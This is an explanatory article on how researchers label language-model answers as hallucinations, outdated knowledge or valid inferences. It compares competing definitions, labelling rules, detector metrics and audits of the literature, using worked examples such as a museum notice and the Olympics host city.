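# How AI outputs are labelled as hallucination, outdated knowledge or legitimate inference

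## How an answer comes to be labelled a hallucination

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next, and it writes answers by predicting one word after another. Its answers read fluently whether or not they are true. When a model states something false, or adds something that the document it was given does not support, researchers call this a hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to psychology, where it means an unreal perception that feels real, and gives its standard meaning for generated text as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Other researchers define the term differently, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus definition.

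A hallucination detector predicts whether an answer is hallucinated, so that software can withhold the answer or send it to a person for checking. Its builders need answers already labelled "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated", both to train the detector and to measure how often it is right once finished.

Most labels are undisputed, but three kinds of answer cause disagreement. A stale answer was correct at an earlier date but no longer is. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with training data ending in September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris has since hosted the Games. *HalluLens* does not count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. A true addition is a correct claim that is missing from the text the labeller checks it against. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination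 Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) instructs annotators to mark an answer "not mentioned", which counts against it, if it calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar and the article never gives his job title. An inference is a claim that the source does not state but a reader could derive from it. The same annotators accept the claim that a company "handles fulfillment logistics" when the article says it picks, packs and ships goods, but another labeller might reject it.

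### From answer to label

The labeller first needs a reference to check the answer against. It can be a one-word gold answer, a source document, the model's training data, or the world at a stated date. These differ greatly in how much they cover. The reference for a trivia question may be just "Paris", while the longest source text in TRIVIA+, which Chen and colleagues built, runs to 94,000 characters. Training data are even harder to consult, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

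The label next depends on which rule is applied. Under *faithfulness*, the reference must support every claim in the answer. Under *factual correctness*, no claim may be false, whether or not the reference mentions it. A claim that the reference doesn't support is either contradicted, meaning that the reference conflicts with it, or absent, meaning that the reference neither supports nor conflicts with it. Both kinds fail under faithfulness, but an absent claim fails under factual correctness only if it is false. The rules also give different results when the reference itself contains an error. A claim that repeats the error passes under faithfulness, and Chen and colleagues tell their annotators to accept such a claim even when the error is well known.

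The labeller also has to choose how much text each label covers. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators mark spans of words. Chen and colleagues label sentences. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, have a language model split long answers into single claims, and a model then checks each claim against passages from Wikipedia. A labeller can also give one verdict on the whole answer, which is quicker but leaves no record of what was wrong.

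A label source, which can be a person or an automated method, then assigns the labels. One automated method that takes little computation is a metric such as ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. The researcher picks a threshold and labels every answer below it a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that use different thresholds. Xin Qiu and Risto Miikkulainen accept an answer that scores above 0.3, whereas Fan Yin and colleagues require at least 0.5 in their main experiments, so an answer that scores 0.4 is correct in the first study and a hallucination in the second. Another method is an entailment model, which estimates whether the answer follows from the reference. A third is a judge, a language model that receives the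 question, the reference and the answer along with an instruction to assign the label.

Human judgement is still the usual standard for these labels, but a single annotator is not very reliable. Chen and colleagues gave eighteen annotators two rounds of training, after which an individual's labels were right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. The team therefore collected several votes per sentence. In the first round of labelling, two people labelled each sentence, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two joined if fewer than three of the four agreed. For the remaining two thirds of the data, the team dropped its weakest annotators and collected three votes per sentence.

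The last step is to combine the labels into a single yes or no. When the same sentence has several labels, the majority label is usually used, sometimes with adjudication, a further review of the cases where the labels disagree. When different sentences or claims are labelled separately, the answer usually gets the worst of their labels, so one bad claim is enough to make it a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues, for instance, have human annotators read the question, pick out the specific claims in the answer, read the reference, and check each claim against it. If the reference doesn't settle whether a claim is correct, the annotators turn to Wikipedia or a web search. They label the answer a hallucination if any claim fails. With "Paris" as the reference, "Paris, founded in 1887" fails because the date is wrong, even though it answers the question correctly. "I am not sure" passes because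 it contains no claim that could fail.

### Four claims about a museum

An invented case shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a model has the following notice to work from:

> The Harbour Museum in Bergen is open from Tuesday to Sunday, 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. Adults pay 120 kroner.

A visitor asks about the museum, and the model's answer contains four claims. In this example, the notice is accurate and the museum closes on Mondays.

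| Claim in the answer | Relation to the notice | Under faithfulness | Under factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults pay 120 kroner. | supported | acceptable | acceptable |
| The museum stays open until 6 p.m. | contradicted | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| It stands in Norway's second-largest city. | absent: a true addition | hallucinated | acceptable |
| It is closed on Mondays. | an inference | acceptable if derived claims count as supported, otherwise hallucinated | acceptable |

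If the labeller counts individual claims, one quarter of the answer is hallucinated under factual correctness and one half under faithfulness, or three quarters if the labeller requires the notice to mention Mondays. If one bad claim makes the whole answer a hallucination, the wrong closing time is enough under either rule, and the final label does not show the disagreement about the other claims.

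Without the sentence about 6 p.m., the answer becomes acceptable under factual correctness but is still a hallucination under faithfulness, only because it includes a correct remark about the size of Bergen. Without that remark as well, the verdict under faithfulness depends only on whether "open from Tuesday to Sunday" supports "closed on Mondays". Most people would say that it does, but a labeller told to accept only what the text states would have some reason to say that it does not.

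Long answers are also more likely to fail when one bad claim is enough to fail the whole answer. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being labelled bad, an answer with four claims would fail about 19% of the time and one with twenty claims about 64% of the time. Claims in real answers are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but two models with the same error rate per claim can get very different scores per answer if one writes longer answers.

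### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Much of the literature sorts hallucinations using two older terms, *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*. Maynez and colleagues used them in a study of 500 BBC news articles, each with four one-sentence summaries by machine and one by the journalist. In their usage, an intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. For example, one machine summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", although the article presented him as a likely rival for the office. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document does not contain. The journalist's summary of the same article dated the election to 2016, which was correct but did not appear in the rest of the article.

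That second example was typical. Three annotators read every summary, and 76.9% of the journalists' sentences contained at least one word that all three marked as hallucinated, about the same as for the machines (73.1% to 79.3%). The BBC sentences introduce their articles and often carry information of their own, so the high rate doesn't show that the journalists made things up. But when annotators checked the hallucinated machine summaries against outside sources, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were errors. For the summarizers of 2020, then, absence from the source was a good sign that a statement was false, but not proof. Maynez and colleagues thought true additions acceptable if they made for a better summary, and they did not count anything a reader could infer from the document as a hallucination.

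Ji and colleagues adopted the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, and most later authors start from their definitions. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output cannot be verified from it. If the source says an Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019 and the summary says 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source does not mention, the addition is extrinsic and may well be true.

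Later papers define "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" differently. Bang and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic if it contradicts the input or lacks support in it. Agnimo and colleagues use the same definitions, while Chen and colleagues keep the older ones. The remark that Bergen is Norway's second-largest city, which is absent from the input, is therefore an extrinsic hallucination in the 2022 sense but an intrinsic one for Agnimo and colleagues. The terms "contradicted" and "absent" are less ambiguous.

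### How labels train and score a detector

A detector takes an answer, sometimes with the reference, and outputs either a verdict or a score that should be higher for hallucinated answers. Some detectors learn directly from labels. In an early example, Maynez and colleagues further trained an entailment model on their annotators' labels and used it to choose the best of the four machine summaries for each article. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for the best single system to 31.7%, although the same model reached 31.5% without the extra training. Other detectors need no labelled examples. SelfCheckGPT, for example, samples several answers from a model and measures whether they are consistent with each other.

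Even a detector of that kind meets the labels when its makers, or anyone else, want to know how good it is. An answer that the detector flags and the labels call acceptable is a false positive; a false negative is the reverse. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that the labels call hallucinated. *Recall* is the share of the answers labelled hallucinated that the detector flags. A detector can buy one with the other. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the hallucinated spans, one version of SelfCheckGPT tested by Chen and colleagues reached a recall of 0.938 with a precision of 0.209, which means that it caught nearly everything and that about four in five of its alarms were false. *F1* combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

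F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For that detector it comes to 0.342.

These three measures require a threshold score above which the detector flags an answer as a hallucination. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold for SelfCheckGPT that gave the best F1 on the test labels, and acknowledge that this may overstate its performance. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold to be chosen. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. F1 and AUROC can rank detectors differently. On TRIVIA+, a plain judge had a higher F1 than another version of SelfCheckGPT (0.694 to 0.675) but a lower AUROC (0.766 to 0.795), though a judge that answers only yes or no produces just two scores,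 which leaves little ranking for AUROC to measure.

All four numbers compare the detector's output with the labels, so relabelling the answers can change them even when the detector's output stays the same. For example, a detector might flag 50 of 100 answers when 40 are labelled hallucinations, with 30 answers in both groups. Its precision is 0.60, its recall 0.75 and its F1 0.67. If the only fault in ten of the twenty false positives is a true addition, and relabelling the set under faithfulness changes only those ten labels, then 50 answers are labelled hallucinations and the detector has flagged 40 of them. Precision, recall and F1 all become 0.80.

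So it matters how far one can trust the labels, and the usual check is to have two people label the same answers independently. Raw agreement overstates their success, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's *kappa* removes that part. The formula, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* sets it out, is

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

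where P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 271 of 300 answers, or 90.3%. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about half, and kappa was 0.808.

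The same raw agreement can mean much less where hallucinations are rare. If two people each mark five answers in a hundred and never mark the same one, they still agree on 90 of the hundred. Chance agreement is then 0.905 and kappa is about −0.05. Long sources also seem to lower agreement. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues report 0.46 on a version of kappa for more than two labellers, and they attribute the low figure to how hard and ambiguous the material is. A high kappa also doesn't show which rule the labels follow. Valjakka and colleagues point out that people who all judge answers by faithfulness may agree closely and still produce labels that do not measure factual correctness.

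## Conceptual work: competing definitions applied to the same answers

The rule that labellers follow depends on how "hallucination" is defined. Many recent surveys count every factual error, including outdated answers. Bang and colleagues, in HalluLens, count only answers that depart from the model's training data or its input. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, leave the standard open and ask whoever assigns the label to state it. These are proposals about how to use a word, so no experiment could prove one of them right. But anyone can apply all three to the same answers, see where the labels differ, and consider whether labellers could use each one in practice.

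### Every factual error

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". They list outdated knowledge among the causes, because a model's knowledge is fixed when training ends but the facts can change. They also list falsehoods learned from training data, such as the claim that Thomas Edison alone invented the light bulb. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) has a similar category, "factuality hallucination", for text that conflicts with world knowledge.

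*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) groups outdated facts with anachronisms and other errors about time in a category called "temporal disorientation", and puts the category at 12% of identified hallucinations. But its example, the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016, was never true. Because the category includes both claims like this and answers that used to be correct, the 12% figure can't show how many hallucinations come from outdated knowledge.

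The same taxonomies class faulty inference as hallucination. Cossio attributes 19% of cases to "logical inconsistencies", such as an arithmetic error in a worked solution, and Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations into eleven types, one of which, "factual inference error", covers confusion between periods, people or events and mistakes about the order of cause and effect. All of these are mistakes, so they give a labeller no reason to reject a sound conclusion, such as that a museum open from Tuesday to Sunday is closed on Mondays.

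These papers differ on whether true information that is missing from the reference text counts as hallucination. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797. They call the addition an extrinsic hallucination because the reference does not contain it, though they grant that it may be accurate. Xu and colleagues count unsupported information as hallucination only when the task requires strict adherence to a given text, and exempt tasks that ask for new information. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) also makes the label depend on the task, because additions in open-ended conversation can be acceptable or even necessary as long as they are not false.

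Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, put the broad definition into symbols. For a question *q*, F(*q*) is the set of acceptable answers, and the model hallucinates if

LLM(*q*) ∉ F(*q*)

which means that its answer lies outside the set. They add a "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is true but none follows from anything in the training data. Their reasoning is that such an answer is right only by coincidence, so its correctness is no ground for trusting the model. On this point they are stricter than a rule against factual errors would be. F(*q*) also has no date attached, so the formula does not determine when "Tokyo" stops being an acceptable answer to a question about the latest Summer Olympics.

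*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) does bring in dates. It defines the staleness of a fact *f* as

τ(*f*) = P[ *f* is outdated at t<sub>query</sub> | *f* was true at t<sub>cutoff</sub> ]

or the probability that a fact which was true at the end of the training data is out of date when the user asks. The paper calls the resulting errors "temporal hallucinations". To take an invented figure, if 4% of the facts in a test go out of date within a year, a model that reproduces its training data perfectly goes from a hallucination rate of zero to 4% without changing at all. A comparison between an older and a newer model then partly measures their ages.

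The argument for the broad definition is that an outdated answer misinforms the reader even if it was once correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* gives the example of someone who asks for the current treatment of a disease and receives superseded guidelines. Alansari and Luqman include outdated law in their definition of legal hallucination for much the same reason.

### Training data and input

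Bang and colleagues argue that factuality and hallucination need different standards. Judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. They judge hallucination by comparing the output with the model's training data or prompt.

Under Bang and colleagues' definitions, the Tokyo answer is a factuality failure but not a hallucination, because it is out of date but matches training data that end in September 2023. If the same model names Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, that is an extrinsic hallucination. Suppose instead that the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers Paris, the answer is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the input.

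A model with outdated training data can still hallucinate about recent events. If the same model is asked who won a particular race in Paris in 2024, it has no earlier answer to repeat, so it can only decline to answer or invent a name. Bang and colleagues list questions about recent events among the causes of extrinsic hallucination. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model with a 2023 cutoff will confidently hallucinate answers about 2025. Bang and colleagues would call those answers hallucinations if the model made them up, but not if it repeated something that used to be true.

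They also don't count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if the claim is controversial or a common myth. They therefore treat errors on TruthfulQA, a well-known test of popular misconceptions, as failures of factuality.

### A stated reference world

Liu and colleagues start from a disagreement that neither of these definitions resolves. A passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarization might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, and one who works on general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues think that the two have simply assumed different worlds, and their definition makes the assumption explicit. It begins with a *reference world model*:

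W = (S, H, R)

S is the set of possible states of the world. H is the set of possible interaction histories, which can include instructions, earlier dialogue and logs. R is a set of rules that determine which states and histories can go together. In practice, W might be a document, a database, a simulator or the position on a chessboard.

Given an input *x*, a *view function* V selects the part of the world that is relevant:

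V(W, *x*) ⊆ S × H

In the worked examples, V is what the model can see. For a question with no document attached it is empty, but W still exists. A *conflict policy* P determines which source prevails when two disagree, for instance that retrieved documents override the model's memory. C(*y*) is the set of separate claims in the output *y*. A *truth function* then gives each claim *c* one of three values:

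T<sub>W,P</sub>(*x*, *c*) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

The output *y* hallucinates with respect to W and P if and only if C(*y*) contains at least one claim *c* for which T<sub>W,P</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false.

One false claim is therefore enough to make an answer a hallucination, and unknown claims don't count. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with Freedonia, the country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. A retrieved document explains that Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital. The model still answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. The claims about the capital are false and the claim about the population is unknown, so only the claims about the capital make the answer a hallucination.

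For the Olympics question, W could be a list of host cities. If the list dates from December 2024, T is false for "Tokyo" and the model hallucinates, but if it dates from September 2023, T is true and the model does not. Liu and colleagues work through a similar open question, about the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, taking real-world facts as W and letting them override the model's memory. Applied to the Olympics question, those choices make "Tokyo" a hallucination.

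### Five answers under three definitions

The table includes "Tokyo" and four other answers. Two are the remarks about Bergen and Mondays from the museum example, and the third is the story about Edison. In the fourth, from HalluLens, the model describes the unique collection of novels at Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore that the user asked about.

| Answer | Every factual error | HalluLens | Reference world |
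|---|---|---|---|
| Stale answer: the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo | hallucination | factuality failure, not a hallucination | hallucination if W is dated after the Paris Games, acceptable if W is dated at the cutoff |
| True addition: Bergen is Norway's second-largest city | acceptable, unless the task requires strict adherence to the notice | intrinsic hallucination, because the notice does not support it | acceptable, unless R makes the notice a complete account |
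| Inference: the museum is closed on Mondays | acceptable | acceptable if "supported" includes what follows from the notice | acceptable: true if R treats the list of days as complete, otherwise unknown |
| Myth: Edison alone invented the light bulb | hallucination | factuality failure if the training data contain the myth | hallucination if W is the historical record; if W is the training data, P decides between conflicting accounts |
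| Invention: Storyhouse has a unique collection of novels | hallucination | extrinsic hallucination | hallucination if W covers every bookstore in Hong Kong, unknown if W is an encyclopedia that never mentions it |

The HalluLens entry for the true addition is uncertain because the paper supports two verdicts. HalluLens defines intrinsic hallucination to include output that the input does not support, which makes the remark about Bergen a hallucination. But it also states that content supported by any part of the training data is not a hallucination, which would clear the remark. The table follows the definition. If the user had asked about Bergen without supplying a notice, the two statements would not conflict and the remark would be acceptable.

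The bookstore is clearly invented, but the reference-world definition may not count it as a hallucination, because a limited W may not contain enough information to establish whether the shop exists. This also raises a problem for the claim by Liu and colleagues that their definition covers the earlier ones. Under the faithfulness definition, a claim that is absent from the source is a hallucination, but their truth function would normally return "unknown" for it, so it would not be labelled as one. The two definitions give the same result only if R specifies that the source is complete, so that anything missing from it is false.

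That is sometimes reasonable. In another of their examples, a software agent tries to click a "Submit" button on a web page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. The page's code lists every button, so a button missing from the code does not exist. A museum notice is different, because nobody would conclude that Bergen is not Norway's second-largest city just because a list of opening hours doesn't mention it. A labeller who wants to penalize the remark would do better to count "unknown" as a failure. HalluLens does something similar in its test of short answers. It counts "unverifiable" answers as hallucinations, along with incorrect ones, because every question in the test has an answer.

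### Training data that outsiders cannot read

HalluLens has a clear standard in theory, but in practice its labels depend on Wikipedia, since few outsiders can inspect a model's training data. For short questions, a language model writes a question and its answer from a section of a Wikipedia page. For long answers, a model checks each claim against the five most similar Wikipedia passages. Bang and colleagues exclude web search at this step because it would bring in facts from after the cutoff. Agnimo and colleagues use the same tests and describe the standard as knowledge that the model is "expected to have encountered during pretraining", which is an assumption about the training data rather than a fact about it.

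This substitution can reverse a label. If the training data contain the Edison myth, a model that repeats it is not hallucinating under the definition, but a labeller who checks the claim against an accurate Wikipedia page will mark it as a hallucination. Conversely, a true claim that the model learned from a local newspaper may have no support in Wikipedia even though it is in the training data. The questions come from GoodWiki, a collection of Wikipedia pages published in September 2023, so a model trained on later data could also be marked wrong for a more recent answer. Wikipedia may still be the best stand-in available, but the labels are closer to measuring disagreement with Wikipedia than with the training data.

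Bang and colleagues handle the invented businesses differently, using a search engine to confirm that names such as Storyhouse did not appear on the web. This does not directly check any model's training data, but a name that a search engine cannot find is unlikely to be in that data.

Some researchers know what their model was trained on. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) chose GPT-J, whose original training data are public and contain nothing from after 2020. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles created since then, once in the ordinary way and once with a method that protects privacy by limiting how much the model can learn from any single passage. They use "hallucination" for false information and, unless they state otherwise, only when the training data do not support it. To score a generated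 article, they compared its claims only with the original Wikipedia article on the same topic, a small part of the training data available to them.

Five graduate students also rated a sample of claims, with two students rating each claim. They judged separately whether the claim was true and whether the source text supported it. In the articles with higher automated scores, the privately trained model averaged 0.43 for truth and 0.32 for support, while the ordinary model averaged 0.51 and 0.54. The raters seem to have accepted as true a fair number of the private model's claims that the article did not support, so its apparent hallucination rate depends on whether one measures truth or support.

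A second difficulty would remain even if every company published its training data. A large enough collection of web text supports many falsehoods, often alongside their corrections, so both sides of a contradiction will pass a rule that accepts support from any part of it. For example, a model with a September 2023 cutoff might name Rio de Janeiro as the latest Summer Olympics host. Pages written between 2016 and 2021 describe Rio that way, so the answer appears to pass, even though the same data include the Tokyo Games.

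Bang and colleagues want a separate benchmark for factuality and do not claim that such answers are harmless. Their distinction helps developers, who need to know whether a model distorted good data or accurately repeated bad data. However, the hallucination rate alone does not show readers how many false answers the rule excluded.

### Choosing the world and its date

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that open questions have no single complete W. They recommend using a limited, versioned reference, such as a Wikipedia snapshot or a set of clinical guidelines, and describe the result as consistency with that reference rather than absolute truth. They also accept that a conflict policy can be subjective, and they leave worlds that change over time to future work.

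One objection is that this only moves the argument, since two researchers who disagreed about whether "Tokyo" is a hallucination will now disagree about which date W should have. Liu and colleagues reply that evaluators already make these choices without stating them, and that stating them lets readers interpret and compare the labels. This seems right, because if one benchmark uses a reference from 2023 and another a reference from 2024, a reader can see why they label the same answer differently. But the definition does not tell anyone which date to use. The date should surely be today's for a person asking about current medical treatment, and it should be the training cutoff for a study of how well a model retained its training data.

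The formal definition also conflicts with the commentary on it. Liu and colleagues write that hallucination covers only mistaken pictures of the world, and they exclude cases in which a model is uncertain but training has rewarded it for sounding confident. The formula doesn't exclude these cases, because it depends only on whether a claim is false. A labeller usually can't tell from the output which kind of failure produced it.

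A labeller with a dated reference can sort stale answers more finely. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses the histories of 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database that records who held a position and when. A fact has *drifted* if the recorded answer at the model's cutoff differs from the answer in the latest copy of the database used in the study. The paper then compares wrong answers with these histories. Suppose that A coached a team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023 and C after that, and that a user asks in 2026 who the coach is. If a model with a 2022 cutoff names B, its answer was current at the cutoff. If it names A, its answer was already out of date at the cutoff. The same is true if a model with a 2024 cutoff names B, because C had taken over by then. If a model names D, who never held the job, Elbadry and colleagues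 call the answer a confabulation.

By this scheme, "Tokyo" from the model with the 2023 cutoff was current at the cutoff and "Rio" was not. The "any part of the training data" rule does not distinguish the two. The method depends on good records. Elbadry and colleagues used only four kinds of fact, such as heads of government and head coaches, and only years in which one holder had the role all year. They also warn that an answer may be unmatched because the records are incomplete, not because the model invented it.

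### Different remedies

Bang and colleagues separate outdated answers from hallucinations because the two need different fixes. A model that declines to answer when it lacks knowledge will hallucinate less, but it will not know more. To correct outdated knowledge, developers have to supply new information, for instance by letting the model retrieve documents. Results from HalluLens support the claim that declining reduces hallucination without adding knowledge. On short questions, Llama-3.1-405B declined 56.77% of the time and was wrong in 26.84% of the answers it gave, while GPT-4o declined 4.13% of the time and was wrong in 45.15% of its answers. GPT-4o hallucinated more by this measure, but it answered 52.59% of all questions correctly, compared with 31.62% for Llama.

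Elbadry and colleagues offer evidence that the two failures also differ in a model's internal activity. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to predict whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. Across six models, its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.93, while existing methods for detecting incorrect or uncertain answers scored 0.49 to 0.56, close to guessing. Another probe separated answers that were already outdated at the cutoff from answers that matched no recorded holder, with an average AUROC of 0.96. In a simulation where the system could look up 20% of the questions, the probe for changed facts found 63% of the stale ones, compared with 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty about its first word.

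Elbadry and colleagues tested whether the older methods could detect that a fact had changed, and the methods scored near chance. They are therefore unreliable for deciding when to look up a newer answer. But they were designed to find wrong or uncertain answers, and a model can also be wrong about a fact that hasn't changed, so the scores are not evidence that the methods fail at their original task.

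Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (*Rethinking Hallucinations*, 2026) reach a related conclusion by varying the prompt. They gave sixteen models multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks and changed details such as the order of the options. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, overall accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point, but the models changed their answers to more than half of the questions. In one case about a pregnant patient, Llama3-8B switched between answers, while the Instruct version of the same model always chose tetracycline, which was wrong and carries known risks in pregnancy. Measuring uncertainty can expose errors when a model's answers vary. Consistent errors, which Ganesh and colleagues say include outdated information and myths, require checking against outside sources or better training data.

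But they call both kinds hallucinations. The need for different remedies is a good reason to record which kind of error an answer contains, but a much weaker reason to exclude stale answers from the category. A single category can include problems that need different remedies, as pneumonia does.

Finer labels would need names that people use consistently, but researchers already use the obvious candidate, "confabulation", in conflicting ways. Ganesh and colleagues note that some researchers use it for random errors that change from one attempt to the next. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist when the prompt or sampling changes, and they list missing information from after the cutoff as one cause. Elbadry and colleagues use it for an answer that matches no one in the records. A persistent "Tokyo" could be a confabulation under Kim and colleagues' definition, but not under the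 other two.

The choice of definition also affects how good a detector appears to be. Ganesh and colleagues found that existing detection methods mostly detect whether a model is consistent, not whether it is correct. Such a detector will probably not flag the answer of a model that says "Tokyo" every time. This is a false negative that lowers the detector's recall if the labels count every factual error, but a correct result if they follow HalluLens.

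## Surveys and audits: what researchers mean and what their papers measure

Kim and colleagues studied how researchers define hallucination in practice by reading published papers and questioning some of the people who wrote them. They collected every text-based paper with "hallucination" in its title from five leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2021 and 2025, then sorted the 91 papers by definition.

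| What the paper counts as hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| any factual error, however confident | 36 | 40% |
| a confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| output unfaithful to a source | 19 | 21% |
| output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

Kim and colleagues favour the definition based on confidence. They consider a confident error more dangerous than an answer of "I don't know" because the error gives readers no cue to check it. They want researchers to report admitted uncertainty separately.

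Even papers that adopt this definition often don't follow it. According to the audit's paper-by-paper list, 15 of the 32 distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, though some of those don't act on the distinction. Seven use uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination, and ten treat all wrong answers alike.

In an earlier audit, from 2024, Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues examined 103 publications and surveyed 171 practitioners, and also found that definitions of hallucination vary. Another review from that year, which covered fourteen bibliographic databases, found no consistent usage, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). The general finding is therefore fairly secure, but the exact percentages depend on how Kim and colleagues chose and sorted the papers. They left out TruthfulQA, which appeared at one of the five conferences in 2022 and which many researchers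 use as a hallucination benchmark, because its title lacks the word. They also put HalluLens under "any factual error", although HalluLens exempts stale answers that match the training data. None of the audit's questions was about stale answers or inferences, so it can't show how often papers label them in each way.

### Twenty-four replies

Of the 24 first authors who answered the survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work did so. They replied before seeing the hypotheses or the proposed categories. When asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose the one between lacking the relevant knowledge and misapplying it, and 18 chose the one between errors that come from training and errors that arise as the model writes.

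The gap between 23 and four is large, but the sample is small and the authors volunteered. Even if they were a random sample, four out of 24 would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 36%. The survey also used "uncertainty" for both doubt that the model expresses in words and doubt that a researcher estimates from, say, the model's word probabilities. An author could agree that a statistical estimate is not a hallucination and still want to label "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1968" as one.

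### Asking the same question again

Kim and colleagues also divide confident errors into two kinds, using a test that needs no access to the inside of the model:

1. Ask the question and compare the answer with the reference. If it is correct, there is no hallucination.
2. If it is not, ask again in about ten other wordings that mean the same and give no hints. The full version also varies the instructions and how randomly the model picks its words.
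3. If any answer is correct, label the error a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah's.
4. If no answer is correct but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, label the case *expressed uncertainty*.
5. If every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, label the error a *confabulation*.

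Illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations, and expressed uncertainty does not. Suppose the invented museum opened in 1974 and a researcher asks a model, "In what year did the Harbour Museum in Bergen open?" The researcher then tries ten rephrasings, such as "When did Bergen's Harbour Museum first admit visitors?" The table gives four possible outcomes.

| Answer to the original question | Answers to the ten rephrasings | Label | Hallucination? |
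|---|---|---|---|
| "1968" | ten wrong years | confabulation | yes |
| "1968" | nine wrong years, one "1974" | semantic illusion | yes |
| "1968" | nine wrong years, one "I don't know" | expressed uncertainty | no |
| "I don't know" | nine "I don't know", one "1974" | semantic illusion | yes |

Adding rephrasings can change a label in only one direction. If an eleventh wording produces "1974" in the first case, the confabulation becomes an illusion, and later wordings cannot reverse this because one correct answer is enough. If the eleventh reply is "I don't know", the confabulation becomes expressed uncertainty, which a later correct answer could still turn into an illusion. The share of confabulations can therefore only fall as the researcher adds prompts, and Kim and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on how often the model cannot reach the right answer.

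The last two rows of the table are awkward for a definition based on confidence. In the third, the user saw a confident "1968", but the label is not a hallucination because the model's answer to a reworded question expressed doubt. In the fourth, the user saw an honest "I don't know", which the formal definition counts as a hallucination. Both results occur because the definition applies the label to the question and all the model's answers to its variants, rather than to the answer the user reads.

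Ten rephrasings seem to be enough for stable labels. Kim and colleagues compared labels from about ten rephrasings with labels from all 30, and kappa was around 0.8. It is less clear that every illusion is evidence of knowledge. For the median illusion, one of the two main models was correct on 17% of the rephrasings and the other on 13%. If a model's answers were guesses, each with an independent 5% chance of being right, at least one would be correct about 40% of the time in ten attempts and about 79% of the time in thirty. The team checked that the rephrasings did not make the right answer more likely. This rules out hints in the wording, but some of the correct answers could still be lucky guesses.

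### Stale answers and faulty references

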